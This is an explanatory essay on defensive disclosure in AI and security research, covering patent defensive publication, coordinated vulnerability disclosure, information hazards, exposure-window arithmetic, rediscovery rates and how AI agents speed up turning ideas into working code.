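# Defensive disclosure in AI research and the timing of publication

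## What defensive disclosure means

Defensive disclosure means making an idea known to reduce the harm others could do with it or the exclusive advantage they could gain from it. Industrial firms do this when they publish an invention so that nobody can patent it. Computer-security researchers do it when they report a flaw so that somebody repairs it. AI researchers have borrowed from both practices, which do not always suit AI research.

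Suppose that some years ago a speech researcher saw that a new technique would let a computer imitate a particular person's voice over the telephone. She had not built it but was fairly sure it would work. She knew of no defence that banks could put in place soon, and recent papers suggested that other groups were close. Publishing the idea would alert the banks, but also fraudsters who would never have thought of it themselves. If she kept quiet, a fraudster who thought of it independently might be the first to use it. Criminals have used artificial speech to pass as a company's chief executive, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) mention in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

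### Defensive publication in patent law

In patent law, defensive disclosure is called defensive publication. A patent office grants a patent only if an invention is new and not obvious compared with the prior art, which is everything already available to the public. Once an inventor has published, rivals can no longer claim the invention as new. The inventor gives up the chance of a monopoly but keeps the right to go on using the invention, which patent lawyers call freedom to operate.

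In *Defensive Publishing*, Henkel and Pangerl (2008) identify several points at which a publication can take effect in the European patent system. A rival may read it and decide not to file, or an examiner may find it and refuse the application. If the patent is granted, anyone can oppose it within nine months. After that, the original inventor can still ask a court to invalidate it, even as a defendant in an infringement suit.

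"Available to the public" is a legal test that depends little on how many people read the disclosure. In one European case, the appeal board ruled that an insert in a small-ads newspaper from the Copenhagen suburbs met the test. Two firms in Henkel and Pangerl's sample pinned their disclosures to a notice board at the factory gate.

In the United States, however, a text fully anticipates a later claim only if it is an "enabling disclosure", from which a person of ordinary skill in the field could make the invention without undue experimentation. Patents offer exclusivity in return for knowledge, so an applicant has nothing to offer in exchange if the public already possesses the invention. Naming an invention is not enough to put the public in possession of it. USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, includes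 a case about a rose. Catalogues had printed colour pictures of the rose more than a year before its breeder applied for a patent. The court held that the pictures had not put the public in possession of the rose, because they left out the grafting process that other breeders needed.

The other requirements are easy to meet. Examiners presume that a text is enabling until the applicant shows otherwise, and nobody has to prove that the invention works. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, upheld the invalidation of two Agilent patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The prior art was an abandoned application in which Pioneer Hi-Bred had proposed a huge number of chemical modifications and demonstrated none. *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (Patently-O, 2025) explains that a patent must enable the full scope of its claims, while prior art need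 enable only one embodiment. The Supreme Court declined to hear Agilent's appeal (Kass, *High Court Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute*, 2026). An untested proposal can therefore block a patent if a skilled reader could build at least one version of it.

Henkel and Pangerl held 56 interviews, 44 of them with patent professionals at 37 companies, most of them German. Of these companies, 26 (70 percent) used defensive publication at least occasionally. Among the 22 that gave figures, the median firm published between 6 and 10 percent of its inventions this way, and the highest figure was 35 percent. The sample is not representative and leans towards large firms, so the 70 percent figure is better evidence that the practice is ordinary than of its true rate.

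IBM practised defensive disclosure on a large scale. A 1956 antitrust settlement required the company to license its patents to anyone who asked, which made exclusivity much less valuable. In 1958 it founded a bulletin for defensive publications. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, count 119 entries that year, against 378 patent filings, and 4,229 at the peak in 1990, when IBM patented only one in five of the inventions its staff reported. Once the antitrust pressure lifted, IBM wound the programme down, and its licensing revenue rose from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion by 2000. The increase gives a rough idea of the revenue IBM had forgone, though some of it came from the company's belated decision to start enforcing its patents.

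Henkel and Pangerl write the firm's choice as a comparison of expected values, and a simplified form of it is useful well outside patent law. Let F be the value of being free to use the invention and X the value of being the only one to use it. Let r be the probability that somebody else re-invents it, and q the probability that this second inventor then applies for a patent, obtains it and can enforce it. Secrecy is worth

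X(1 − r) + F(1 − rq)

and a publication that a court is certain to recognise is worth

F − C

where C is the cost of publishing plus whatever the firm loses by informing its rivals. Publication beats secrecy when rqF > X(1 − r) + C. If nobody else is likely to have the idea, r is close to zero and the firm should keep quiet. If re-invention is nearly certain, secrecy protects no monopoly, and publication wins whenever qF exceeds C.

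A researcher with a dangerous idea has to make a similar calculation, and r, the chance of independent rediscovery, matters just as much to her. But C includes only the firm's own losses, and none of the interviewees mentioned the cost of informing rivals. For the speech researcher, the greatest harm may come from what readers do with the information, and it would fall on other people.

### Disclosure that prompts a repair

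In computer security, disclosure is meant to get a flaw fixed. The finder tells the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and users install it. CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports, warns in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that knowledge of a flaw can strengthen adversaries if the people who run the software cannot act on it. Usually they can, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

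Under full disclosure, someone who finds a flaw publishes everything to everyone at once. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and negotiates an embargo with them, an agreed delay before the public learns of it. Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret. Many people also speak of "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder sets the timetable and expects the vendor to adapt. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects that word as too vague, because the goal is a fix for users, which telling the vendor may not produce. Coordinated disclosure is now official advice. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the National Security Agency and Japanese and Dutch partners, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

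AI researchers began using this vocabulary in the late 2010s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether researchers should delay publishing some findings for security reasons. At the time, those who withheld results mostly did so to protect intellectual property. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), several experts pointed to computer security as a model, and the article suggested that a researcher might delay publishing a finding until a countermeasure could be published with it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that generates text, but withheld the larger trained versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

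OpenAI's critics argued in the same terms. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published it so that others could study the threat and build detectors. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them criticised OpenAI for delaying release by several months, when he took a month or so to be common for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt this comparison. A faked voice works because people recognise each other by voice, which a software vendor cannot patch.

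"Defensive disclosure" is not a settled term in AI. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings use it only for the patent practice, while AI researchers more often discuss "publication norms" or "release practices". The wider sense covers publishing an idea to make it less dangerous or less exclusive, whether or not a patent or a vendor is involved.

### Three aims, and where they conflict

Defensive disclosure can be used to block private ownership. In 1994 the drug company Merck and Washington University in St. Louis started a public database of human gene sequences, which Merck could then use in its own research without spending heavily on patents. Disclosure can also be meant to prompt a defence, as the Grover team hoped to do. A researcher may also publish an idea to end the advantage of someone who already has it, or soon will, and benefits because others don't.

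Whether it is good to end an advantage depends on who holds it. Publishing a technique that attackers are quietly exploiting takes away their element of surprise, but publishing a careful laboratory's technique helps its competitors. One reason for labs to hold back, according to the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research*, is that publishing all safety research immediately would help less safety-conscious labs catch up.

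These aims call for different texts. To be certain of blocking a patent, a researcher must tell a skilled reader how to build the invention. To warn defenders, she wants to say just enough to make them act. A notice at the factory gate can defeat a patent even if hardly anyone reads it, but a warning fails if no defender reads it. Ending an advantage by letting others match the holder is the most demanding aim, because they must both read the text and be able to use it.

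Patent law allows some compromise. In the United States, a text that does not enable its reader to make an invention can still count as evidence that a later invention was obvious, so a vague warning may weaken a rival's patent application without necessarily defeating it. Prior art also needs to enable only one embodiment, so a researcher could defeat a broad claim by describing a harmless version in full, though a rival might then file a narrower claim on the dangerous version. Neither route is fully reliable, so she still needs to be clear about which aim she is serving.

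### What there is to disclose

Researchers have more options than publishing or not publishing. The table orders these options from least to most enabling and lists the main kind of information hazard each carries. Bostrom (2011) introduced the term in *Information Hazards* to mean a risk of harm from spreading true information. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb blueprint. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even if they are already public.

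| What the researcher discloses | What a reader still has to supply | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| That a problem exists | Evidence that anyone can exploit it, and a way to do so | Attention |
| That a solution exists, but not how it works (existence disclosure) | The whole approach | Attention and idea |
| The research direction: a promising line of work, not yet a working method | A method that works | Idea |
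| The method | Code, data and computing power | Idea, shading into data |
| The code | Often data and the computing power for training | Data |
| The trained model | Little more than a use for it | Data |

The items in the upper rows are more dangerous than they look. Bostrom writes that merely showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the general idea. Nonlinear, an organisation that summarised the main writings on information hazards, records a similar argument that realising something could be misused may be harder than all the steps that follow. It also gives an example of a pure attention hazard: people could have poisoned Tylenol capsules for years, but a wave of such cases began only with the publicity.

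How much a publication helps people also depends on what they can already do. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, it most helps those who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A strong scientific insight therefore helps expert groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and a trained model helps those who could not pay for the training. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adapts Bostrom's terms along these lines and adds a "product hazard" for ready-to-use software, which empowers the least skilled attackers and those seeking only amusement.

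They also point out that precautions can conflict. A researcher who says nothing to journalists about voice cloning avoids an attention hazard, but telephone companies may not spend money on defences until the public is worried. Silence can also fail to protect a secret because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who notices an attempt at suppression may conclude that the secret is valuable.

Machine-learning researchers already treat the rows of the table differently, though not necessarily because of security concerns. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), support for compulsory sharing was lower for code, training data and trained models, which respondents thought their colleagues should be encouraged but not forced to share. Researchers can also choose when to release a model and to whom. They can release it in stages, wait until someone else replicates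 it, or give it only to people who apply for access. Since they can disclose more later but can't take anything back, they have a reason to start near the top of the table when in doubt.

### The premises of the case for publishing early

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the Grover team's justification was that malicious actors could easily build such a model themselves, that knowing about an attack helps people prepare for it, and that security through obscurity does not work. The full case for publishing before a defence exists needs four premises.

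1. Others will find the idea anyway. The relevant others are attackers, and they must be likely to find it soon. Taken alone, this premise shows only that publication does little extra harm. It gives no positive reason to publish, since defenders might find the idea unaided as well.
2. Defenders gain more than attackers. This supplies the positive reason. It requires that some defence is possible, that those who could build it will learn of the idea and act, and that they can put the defence in place at a bearable cost.
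3. Waiting costs more than it saves. A researcher can accept the first two premises and still prefer to tell defenders privately and publish in six months. To justify publishing now, the harm that a delay would allow has to exceed the harm that it would prevent.
4. The researcher is entitled to decide. The people who would bear the harm have usually had no say, and colleagues who had the same idea may have chosen silence. One person's decision to publish overrides them all.

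## How a window of opportunity opens and closes

The window opens when attackers can first use an idea and closes when an adequate defence stops them. The timing of both determines whether waiting to publish does more harm than it prevents.

A window is open in theory as soon as someone could work out the idea from what is known, and open in implementation once someone also has the tools, skill and computing power to carry it out. The speech researcher had drawn on published papers, so voice cloning was already open in theory when she thought of it, and probably some time earlier. It opened in implementation later, when somebody could gather enough recordings and run a good enough model to fool a bank clerk. That date varied from person to person. A well-funded laboratory could have built the tool long before a petty fraudster who had to wait for ready-made software.

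Closing the window also takes two steps. Someone finds a defence that works and then, often much later, the people at risk start using it. A bank may know that it should ring customers back on a number it already holds but still need a year to change its procedures, and its customers are no safer until it does.

### Windows of exposure in computer security

Computer-security researchers worked out most of this in 2000, when Schneier (2000) described a "window of exposure" in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. The window lasts until the vendor has patched a flaw and users have installed the patch. Schneier divided it into five phases. At first the flaw exists but nobody has found it. Then a few people know about it, and the risk could be enormous or nonexistent, depending on who they are. More people learn of the flaw when it is announced, and many more can exploit it once an automatic attack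 tool is available. Finally the vendor issues a patch, and the risk falls as people install it, though some never do.

Schneier (2001), in a later *Crypto-Gram*, described the window as the area under a graph of danger against time. Advocates of secrecy want to keep the curve low by limiting what attackers learn, while advocates of full disclosure want to shorten it by pushing vendors to patch sooner. Schneier doubted that either side could control the result. A researcher who keeps quiet can't stop someone else from publishing, and one who publishes can't make the vendor write a patch or the customer install it.

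In *Windows of Vulnerability* (December 2000), Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh compared this kind of picture with records of real break-ins, using the three flaws that caused the most incidents in CERT/CC's files from 1996 to 1999. They had expected break-ins to rise after a flaw became known and fall once a patch appeared. In all three cases, however, the patch had been available for at least a month before sites reported intrusions.

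One of the flaws was in phf, a directory program supplied with popular web servers. The person who discovered the flaw published the details in February 1996, and several organisations issued corrections within weeks. Someone released an attack script in June. Break-ins rose sharply in August and went on until November 1998, so for more than two years attackers got in through a hole that administrators could have closed. Administrators of BIND, software that much of the internet relies on to look up addresses, did better, but successful attacks still continued for about six months.

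Arbaugh and his colleagues concluded that widespread break-ins followed automation more than disclosure. They use "scripting" for any simplification of an attack, including a written recipe, that lets people with little or no skill carry it out. In this report's terms, a script opens the window in implementation for a much larger group. Disclosure still matters because a flaw has to be revealed before anyone can script it, and the interval between the two can be very short. On 10 July 1998 a developer at the University of Washington announced a flaw in a mail server and linked to a fix, but withheld the details. Six days later an anonymous poster published the details and a script. It isn't clear whether the poster worked backwards from the fix or already knew about the flaw.

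Many victims never report a break-in, so these records are incomplete, and the three flaws with the most incidents are unlikely to be typical. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that one formula fitted the growth in reported incidents for each of the same three flaws, which makes it less likely that the pattern was a quirk of one program. The analysis does not cover flaws that vendors repaired quietly and attackers ignored. The finding that patches were known but not in use is harder to dismiss, because it depends only on the dates.

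### Prior art

A window of opportunity can close in four ways. Publication alone can close it by creating prior art, which makes the idea impossible to own. The window can also close when the weakness is repaired, when crowding leaves too little to gain, or when the target becomes obsolete, but publication alone doesn't cause any of these.

The opportunity here is a patent. A text counts as prior art once it is available to the public, even if nobody has built or installed what it describes. The law article *Publish or Perish* explains that a firm can block a rival's application without describing the exact invention, by publishing something close enough to make it obvious.

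Economists have modelled when a firm would publish its research in the middle of a patent race. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, argue that a firm can have reason to do so even if it wants the patent itself, whereas the usual view was that firms publish only what they don't intend to patent. A patent requires an advance over the prior art, and each publication adds to the prior art. An invention that would have earned a patent before the disclosure is no longer enough of an advance, so the race goes on longer.

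A hypothetical race shows why a firm might publish to raise the threshold for a patent. Suppose a patent requires ten steps beyond the prior art, and the leader has taken nine while the laggard has taken six. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs four. If the laggard publishes its six steps, they become prior art, and a patent now requires sixteen steps from the original starting point. The leader then needs seven more and the laggard ten, which gives the laggard a real chance to catch up. The laggard must publish before the leader files, but it has little reason to do so while it might still win under the old threshold.

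A leader may publish too. In Lichtman, Baker and Kraus's *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000), the leader publishes to reduce what its rival can expect to win, hoping the rival will give up. The paper also considers private bargains in which the laggard agrees not to publish in return for a favourable licence from whoever gets the patent.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. A 2011 US law gave patent priority to the first inventor to file instead of the first person to invent, which put slow filers at a disadvantage. According to *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024), firms then filed fewer patents in technologies where they lagged behind their peers, or abandoned those technologies, and published more scientific papers on them. This fits the models, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that a firm no longer has secrets worth keeping in a field it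 has given up on.

Even a perfectly timed defensive publication only prevents anyone from patenting the idea. It does not prevent misuse, since a fraudster can use voice cloning without owning a patent on it and is unlikely to be deterred by someone else's.

### Repair

Publishing a flaw can get a fix written and installed sooner, but the window closes only once the fix is installed. Schneier mentions a series of credit-card thefts in early 2000 that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server, even though Microsoft had released a patch a year and a half earlier.

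A defence can work without removing the flaw. Schneier argued that a network can close the window, whatever flaw the attacker used, by detecting an attack in progress and responding to it. Similarly, a bank could hold unusual transfers until somebody has checked them, which would stop some frauds even if the clerk believed the voice. Such measures are especially useful against ideas that nobody can patch, but the bank still has to pay for them and accept the delays.

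### Crowding

Some opportunities shrink as more people take them. The best evidence comes from the stock market, where researchers have published many "anomalies", measurable company features that have correlated with higher or lower share returns. An investor who knows of an anomaly can use it to buy shares that look underpriced and bet against those that look overpriced. If enough investors do this, their trades move prices and the profit shrinks.

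McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. Returns could fall after publication because investors had learned of a pattern or because the pattern had been a fluke. To separate these explanations, they used the gap, 56 months on average, between the end of a study's data and its publication in a journal. A fluke should fade as soon as the original data end, before most investors have read about it.

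The average predictor earned 0.582 percent a month during the period the original studies covered. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32-percentage-point difference to investors who learned of the predictor from the research. They regard this as a minimum, since some traders had probably read drafts and begun trading before publication. The result held after controlling for changes over time that affected all the predictors. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, as one would expect if readers were acting on the papers.

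Returns from the anomalies stayed near their pre-publication level for the first two years after publication and fell further in the third and fourth, but never disappeared. They held up better in shares that were risky or expensive to trade, where exploiting the anomaly cost more. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could presumably read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to this kind of trading keep markets separate.

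A later comparison casts doubt on how much of the decline publication caused. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for apparent predictors of returns, and matched the results with about 200 published predictors. After the original data ended, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their returns and the mined ones 51 percent. Because the mined predictors faded about as much, something other than publication may explain much of the decline.

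The comparison is imperfect because the search turned up many of the same themes as the published research, such as companies' investment and share issues. Traders who had read the papers may therefore have reduced the profits on the mined ratios too. Still, the 32 points no longer look like a safe minimum. Publication probably speeds up crowding in markets where readers can act cheaply, though nobody has established by how much.

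Crowding also works in the stock market because each trader who exploits a mispriced share helps to correct the price. Most attacks lack this effect. A second fraudster with a cloned voice doesn't protect the first one's victims, and he finds victims of his own. Publishing the technique would end the first fraudster's exclusive advantage but could increase the total harm. So crowding directly helps a researcher who wants to stop one firm or laboratory from profiting alone. If she wants to prevent fraud, it helps only if the extra frauds alarm banks into acting.

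### Obsolescence

The target may go away. Owners retire old computers, and a voice-cloner has little to attack at a bank that stops identifying customers by voice. Arbaugh and his colleagues add that a flaw can fade because attackers and journalists lose interest in it, although the interest sometimes returns.

Publication may persuade a target's owner to replace it sooner, but does not itself make the target obsolete. A researcher who tells nobody, not even the defenders, is mostly betting that the target will become obsolete before an attacker has the same idea.

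### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how speed and secrecy trade off. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that attackers do not yet have an idea but acquire it at a constant rate r per month, whether by reading about it or by thinking of it themselves. The probability that they have it by month t is 1 − e^(−rt). If the window closes at month T, adding up these probabilities from the start to month T gives the expected exposure, which is the average number of months in which attackers have the idea and defenders are not yet protected:

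T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

The first term is how long the exposure would last if attackers had the idea from the first day. The second is how long they are expected to go without it.

Suppose the speech researcher publishes at once. Attackers then acquire the idea in two months on average, but public alarm gets the banks to adopt a defence in six months. If she tells the banks privately, they take nine months because nobody is pressing them. If she says nothing, the window stays open for five years, until banks replace their telephone systems for other reasons.

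| Policy | r per month | T in months | Expected exposure in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0.5 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Private notice, attackers unlikely to find the idea | 0.02 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Private notice, attackers about to find the idea | 0.5 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Silence, attackers unlikely to find the idea | 0.02 | 60 | 25 |

Private notice is far better than publication if attackers would need years to find the idea, and clearly worse if they would soon find it anyway. The two policies tie when r under private notice is about 0.15, which means attackers would take a little under seven months on average to find the idea. The choice therefore depends largely on how often people rediscover one another's ideas. Silence does badly even at the low rate of 2 percent a month, because there is a 70 percent chance that attackers will have the idea within five years, and no one will have been preparing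 for it.

The formula counts a month as exposed once any attacker has the idea, regardless of how many do. On Schneier's graph the height of the curve also matters, and publication raises it. At r = 0.5, private notice leads to 7.0 months of exposure and publication to 4.1. But under private notice only a few independent discoverers might have the idea, while after publication every fraudster would. If a month of exposure after publication does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a month under private notice, private notice is the better policy. The low rate in the second row also assumes that no bank leaks the warning, which becomes less certain with each additional person she tells.

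### Ideas that nobody can use yet

In the table, attackers can use the idea as soon as they have it. Many ideas are open in theory long before they are open in implementation. Let D be the number of months before anyone can carry the idea out. If D is shorter than T, expected exposure becomes

(T − D) − (e^(−rD) − e^(−rT))/r

and if D is as long as T or longer, exposure is zero.

This can reverse the ranking. If nobody can build a convincing voice-cloner for six months, publishing at once causes no exposure, because the banks have adopted the defence by then. Under private notice, banks adopt it more slowly, which leaves 0.4 months of exposure at the low rate and 2.9 at the high one. A researcher with an idea that nobody can use yet may have a good reason to publish it straight away, but the defence has to be in use within D, not merely known.

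The argument also assumes that publication does not change D. An article that draws attention to a promising technique may attract the people who make it practical. If publication cut D from six months to two, publishing immediately would cause 3.4 months of exposure, and private notice at the low rate would again be much better.

Evidence from patents suggests that earlier publication speeds up other people's work. A 1999 law brought forward the publication of most US patents by two years. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared the affected patents with "twin" European patents that the law didn't affect. After the change, later inventors cited the US patents more often and sooner. Citing a patent is not the same as building a working attack, and patents describe inventions in more detail than a short warning would. But inventors do seem to build on what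 they can read, so it would be rash to assume that D stays fixed.

### AI agents and the step from idea to implementation

D may be shrinking even for unpublished ideas. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work of turning a research idea into running code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 23 percent of assigned tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46 percent in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that testing experimental tools now takes one day, down from several when researchers did it.

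The gains are uneven. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would account for part of the improvement. An attacker working alone would probably see a smaller effect than OpenAI's own staff, who have the company's computing power.

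*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that separates having an idea from carrying it out. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. On each problem, a person or a model decides which experiments to run and describes them in general terms, without writing code. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, then programs each experiment, runs it on a single processor and reports the results, so anyone who can describe an experiment clearly can have it done.

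Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at choosing experiments, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

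The problems were easier than much real research because each came with a quick and reliable way to score a solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Someone developing a new kind of fraud would often lack such a rule, though a person cloning a voice can at least judge the result by listening to it.

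Agents appear to have done less to speed up the arrival of new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this evidence. At OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents still did little high-level planning in August. But that may be changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For its successor in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited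 the agent with key insights.

For now, agents seem to be reducing D faster than they are raising the rate at which attackers think of new ideas. Publishing a bare research direction is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, because turning one into a working method once took months of skilled work and now takes less. Defenders can use the same agents to develop a defence sooner, but a bank also has to approve the defence, train its staff and explain the change to its customers, and coding agents do little to speed that up. If agents cut D from six months to two while the banks still need six, immediate publication leads to the same 3.4 months of exposure as before, even if the article itself doesn't speed anyone up.

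## Whether others would find the idea anyway

The case for publishing early assumes that attackers would soon have the idea anyway. "Soon" means before an adequate defence is in use, because a fraudster who thinks of voice cloning after the banks have changed their procedures can do little with it. In the bank example, publishing at once was better than private notice only if r, the rate at which attackers would otherwise acquire the idea, was above about 0.15 a month, or a chance of more than 80 percent within a year.

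Some attackers might find the idea anyway, while others might not. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable ones. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could have the idea themselves, but many other wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power. The likelihood also depends on what the researcher would disclose, since far fewer people could have an original insight than could rebuild a model from a paper. The two Brown students who replicated GPT-2 started from what OpenAI had published about it, so their success is weak evidence of how many people would have thought of it without that information.

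### The claim that someone else will publish

Researchers often defend publication with the weaker argument that another team would soon publish the same thing. An attacker who never sees a given paper could still discover the idea alone, hear of it from another attacker, or read it in another paper. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to allow for discovery and word of mouth but to ignore other papers. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make, instead of weighing the effect of her own.

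Suppose ten teams have the same idea. Each can truthfully say that its own paper does little extra harm, because one of the other nine will probably publish anyway. But that is true only because the other teams use the same excuse. All ten publish, and attackers get an idea that would have stayed private if every team had held back.

A lone researcher, however, can't set the field's rule. If each of the other nine teams independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all nine do so is only 39 percent, and her silence will probably protect nothing. If a strong norm raised each team's chance to 99 percent, the combined chance would be 91 percent, and her silence would matter a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe's question therefore suits people who can shape the norm, such as conference organisers and heads of large laboratories. A researcher without that influence has to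 treat other people's behaviour as roughly fixed. If she ignores it, she may keep a secret that gets out anyway and lose the chance to warn defenders.

The likelihood that another team will publish an idea is a good reason to publish it now only if that team is about to do so. If the other team would publish in a year, publishing today gives attackers the idea a year early, and banks at risk may need that year to prepare.

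### How often people rediscover software flaws

The best measurements of independent rediscovery come from computer security, where two studies from 2017 arrived at quite different rates.

Ablon and Bogart, of the research institute RAND, obtained the records of a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they took just over 200 of these flaws and checked which ones somebody else had since made public. After a year, outsiders had disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stock of flaws. A flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public.

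*Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used software makers' records to count how many flaws more than one party had found. It covered more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15 and 20 percent were found at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20 percent within 90 days.

Much of the gap comes from what each study could observe. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder went public, which an intelligence agency or criminal group would not have done, so their rate is probably too low. Herr and his colleagues could also count a second finder who had only written to the vendor. But their records included only flaws that somebody had reported, which favours flaws that are easy to find, in popular products that many people search to earn rewards.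 The private group instead had an incentive to collect flaws that would stay secret long enough to be useful.

In the formula, 5.7 percent a year is an r of about 0.005 a month, and 20 percent a year is about 0.019. Even the Android rate over the first 90 days is only about 0.07. All three are well below 0.15, so in 2017 a finder usually had time to tell the vendor first.

Neither study shows how often attackers find a flaw. The security firm VulnCheck provides some indirect evidence. It identified nearly 500 flaws as known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 23 percent of them showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. Many of those attackers must have already known about the flaws, though some may have learned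 of them from a leak or a visible repair. The sample includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show what share of all unpublished flaws they know about.

It is also unclear how far these rates apply to research ideas. Shevlane and Dafoe think finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, which would make rediscovery slower in AI research. It could still be fast where many groups are following the same published lead.

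### Whether AI tools lead everyone to the same flaws

The 2017 rates predate AI tools that search code for flaws. If everyone runs the same few models on the same programs, they may find the same flaws much more often. Open-source developers argued about this in the spring of 2026 on the public mailing list oss-security. One contributor proposed treating any flaw found by a language model as already public, because anyone who asked a similar question would get a similar answer. In support, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw to his team before the embargo had ended.

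Other maintainers had similar experiences. Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maybe a third of the valid security flaws in the file-sharing software Samba were being reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the Linux security list (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). ROI AI (2026), posting in the same thread as Bagnall, had seen little evidence of duplication. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate.

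These accounts can all be true, because duplication depends on how many people are searching a given program for flaws. The Samba figure of one third is the most useful, although it is an informal estimate and Bagnall doesn't say how far apart the duplicate reports arrived. If they arrived within three months, r would be about 0.14 a month, close to the point at which immediate publication beat private notice. However, the people sending these reports were trying to get the flaws fixed, and the rate for attackers could be lower.

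Two well-publicised cases from 2026 are less clear examples of independent rediscovery than they first appear. The first involves PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif and OpenAI's own researchers found the same exploitable flaw on 11 August. But both were taking part in one OpenAI programme, and the PHP Foundation, which had known of an underlying weakness since 2024, had asked for the audit. Google's security firm Wiz is a better example of an independent finder because it used different models, though accounts differ on what it found. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with an additional flaw, while Sundararajan, in *Black October*, credits both security firms with discovering the pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell.

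Attackers may also have found the PHP flaws on their own. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that decoy servers at Amazon recorded attempted attacks about four days before the public disclosure in October. These attempts came more than two months after Calif discovered the flaws, so the attackers could instead have heard about them from one of the many people preparing the fix.

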